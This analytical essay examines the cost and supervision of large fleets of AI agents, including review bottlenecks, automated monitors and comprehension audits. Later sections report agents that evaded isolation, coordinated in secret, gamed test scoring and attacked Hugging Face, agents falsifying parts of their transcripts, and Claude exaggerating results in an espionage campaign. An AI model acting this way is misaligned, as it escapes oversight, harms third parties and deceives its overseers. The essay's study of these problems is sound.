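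Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, and its 50% estimate was very uncertain, ranging from under 2 hours to over 20. Still, the 80% horizon is more relevant to unsupervised work, because half of the jobs at the 50% horizon fail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. If that model's 50% horizon is also 4 to 11 times its 80% horizon, 16 hours at 50% would mean only about 1.5 to 4 hours at 80%.

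People don't yet let agents work for as long as they could. Anthropic found that in the longest-running sessions of Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that it didn't come purely from better models and that existing models could work more autonomously than they do in practice. (These are minutes of the agent's own time, which can't be compared directly with METR's hours of human time.)

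A larger fleet also makes rare mistakes frequent. Suppose one model call in 100,000 does serious damage that the agent can't undo. A single agent running nonstop at the 128 calls an hour in the developers' logs would do such damage about once a month. A fleet of 1,000 would do it more than once an hour.

### Dividing one job among many agents

A thousand agents that answer separate customer emails hardly need to coordinate. On a single project, some steps have to wait for others. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence, *N* agents can speed up the whole by at most

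*speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)*

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 5% of a project is sequential, 10 agents finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 agents 17 times and 1,000 agents 20 times. Using 1,000 agents instead of 100 makes each project cost about nine times as much and saves little time.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies a related idea to research. A second factory can double output, but a second research team adds nothing if it only repeats the first team's discovery. More researchers therefore help only if they can divide a problem into different useful parts and combine the results. In Trammell's model, the effective amount of research is either the research effort available or the amount that current tools can divide and coordinate, whichever is smaller. Standard economic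 models leave out the second quantity, so they imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed.

Two things keep the second quantity finite in AI research. First, experiments take time because each part of a training run must wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating work. Copies of a model have an advantage in this because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of what they have done, but they also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

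Trammell does not argue that this coordination limit will prevent rapid progress. If coordination tools improve as fast as the number of automated researchers grows, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less quickly. If they improve very slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied which case is realistic. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

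Smaller experiments show how much the type of task matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations, using standardised tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked independently amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold under a coordinator.

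Teams of agents can also look better than single agents because they use more tokens. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers reported that a lead agent with several helpers scored 90% higher than a single agent on an internal research test. But their multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. At those rates, a budget that pays for 100 single-agent jobs would pay for about 27 team jobs.

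In February 2026, Willison called a project by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic the most convincing demonstration of what the new Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Sixteen copies of the model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for just under $20,000. The agents worked well in parallel while they had many separate failing tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent had different bugs to find.

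In another experiment, nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, less than a researcher earns. The research problem was to close a gap between two levels of performance. The agents closed 97% of it, while two human researchers closed 23%. The experiment didn't compare nine agents with one, so it doesn't show how much working in parallel contributed.

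### What it costs to check the work

Suppose that each agent needs three minutes of human review for every hour it runs. A fleet of 1,000 agents then keeps 50 reviewers busy. If the fleet never stops, the owner has to employ about 210 people working 40 hours a week to cover every shift. The full cost is

*cost per agent-hour = computing + review minutes ÷ 60 × reviewer's hourly cost*

At $60 an hour, review costs $3 per agent-hour. Computing for the example agent in the previous section costs $1.44, so review makes up 68% of the $4.44 total. At the rate Epoch AI found for benchmark scores, computing would become 13 times cheaper in a year. The total would then fall only to $3.11, and review would make up 96% of it.

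An owner with $10,000 a month could then afford this many agents around the clock:

| Human review per agent-hour | At today's computing cost | After a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 123 |
| 30 seconds | 7 | 22 |
| 3 minutes | 3 | 4 |

Cheaper computing barely enlarges the fleet of an owner who keeps reviewing for three minutes. Cutting review to 30 seconds would roughly double the fleet at today's computing costs and multiply it by five after the fall in cost, so an owner gains more from reviewing less as computing gets cheaper.

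An owner who pays for the agents' mistakes has a reason to keep reviewing their work. If 5% of agent-hours contain a mistake that costs $100, and a reviewer catches 60% of them, review saves $3 per agent-hour, which equals its cost. Neither amount depends on the price of computing, so review that was worthwhile before that price fell is still worthwhile afterwards.

However, the incentive remains strong if somebody else bears the loss, or if the owner takes the profit before anyone discovers the mistakes. Cheaper computing also makes some jobs profitable only if they go unreviewed. An hour of work worth $1 loses money at today's computing cost of $1.44. It would make money at 11 cents, but three minutes of checking would wipe out the profit. Much of the growth in agents could therefore be in work that people barely check.

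### One company's experience

Code review is the best place to observe this because software companies keep records of it. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

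The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of all pull requests. In the researchers' stricter comparison, which controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, AI use accounts for a rise of about 1.5-fold. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Pull requests also got larger, so developers didn't meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

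Review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These are shares of a growing total. People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, about in line with the growth in the number of reviewers, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

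Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19, which is the cost of 19 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If computing gets cheaper while reviewers' pay does not, review will make up a larger share of the total cost, as in the example above.

More code with less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes and hard-to-maintain code, and people may have used AI for safer changes, so He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Human review was still a bottleneck, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer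 than others to go from first human review to merge.

Other software projects show a similar change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests not written by AI but under 30% of those from accounts that run fleets of agents. The Next Web reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, processed about a billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate.

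### Having models check the work

Cheaper models also make automated review cheaper. To review an hour of the example agent's work, a model might read the 300,000 tokens the agent took in and wrote, then write 5,000 tokens of comments. At the prices used for the agent, this would cost 32 cents. After a 13-fold fall in prices, it would cost less than 3 cents.

If this model passed a tenth of the work to a person for a three-minute review, the owner with $10,000 a month could run 6 agents today and 31 after the fall in cost, instead of 3 and 4. The model would have to be accurate for this to be safe. Even if it missed the same share of mistakes as a person, a fleet eight times as large would leave about eight times as many mistakes uncaught.

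McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, which is an argument for combining the two.

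Checking a long agent session is harder than checking a piece of code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Model access, including experiments, cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript.

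The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. An automated reviewer that reads only an agent's report can't be more reliable than that report.

A second automated reviewer may help less than expected if it is a copy of the first. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of mistakes independently would together miss 9%. But copies of the same model share the biases that also limit a team of identical researchers, so they may miss nearly the same mistakes and together still miss close to 30%. A different model could help if it is good enough to understand the work.

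Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, known as scalable oversight, for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Bodkin and colleagues note that these methods have shown progress in limited scenarios, but they know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production. They also doubt that approval means much if the approver doesn't understand the work, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

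Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding on a sample of the work. An independent auditor would choose an experiment or a change to a model and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. Most work would never be audited, which keeps the burden low, but Bodkin and colleagues expect people to take more care because they might have to explain any piece of it. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more thoroughly. No laboratory has published results from such audits, so it is unclear how often staff would fail or how much work the audits would delay.

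### Fleets in practice

Anthropic runs the largest fleet of agents with published figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If each agent-hour needed three minutes of human review, 1,500 people would have to be reviewing around the clock, which would take about 6,300 full-time employees.

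Anthropic instead has an automated monitor check every action before it takes effect. In August, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. It therefore blocked some 21,000 decisions, or about one for every 1,000 agent-hours. A second system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. If each took an hour to examine, little more than one full-time employee would be needed to review them, while the agents work five million hours a week.

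These monitors check for dangerous behaviour, but employees still judge the quality of the work. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic says no area it measured was fully autonomous. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

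Supervision probably limits this fleet more than cost does. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. At the $13 per agent-hour calculated earlier from Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, 30,000 agents would cost about $850 million a quarter, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's own cost per agent should be well below the list price. Anthropic may well use quantized or distilled models for some of these agents, but neither method is documented as a reason for the fleet's size.

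The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together without anyone having planned it. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, on several models, to test how well they could find ways into software. OpenAI intended to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of their search for a way to cheat the test's automated scoring.

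The agents ran into the coordination problems that Trammell describes, and partly solved them. One complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. The agents also developed signals for claiming or stopping a job. According to METR, they reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest.

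Neither cost nor human attention limited the number of agents involved, because OpenAI had already paid for the sessions and no person had to approve the agents' plans. The size of OpenAI's test capped the number, which otherwise depended on how many agents found the others while they were still running. The agents used models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. Quantization and distillation have no documented role in the incident.

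The third case involved a human attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target.

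Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other companies check for the same attacker. Critics also pointed out that ordinary hacking tools had automated many of these steps for years, so the AI's large share of the work might not show how much it added. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it can catch people who misuse them.

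According to Anthropic's report, Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. These errors, and the points where people had to make decisions, probably limited the campaign more than cost did. At $13 an hour, running one agent nonstop for a week on each of 30 targets would cost about $66,000, which is very little for a state. The attackers used a commercial model that Anthropic ran on its own systems, so they didn't need to quantize or distil anything.
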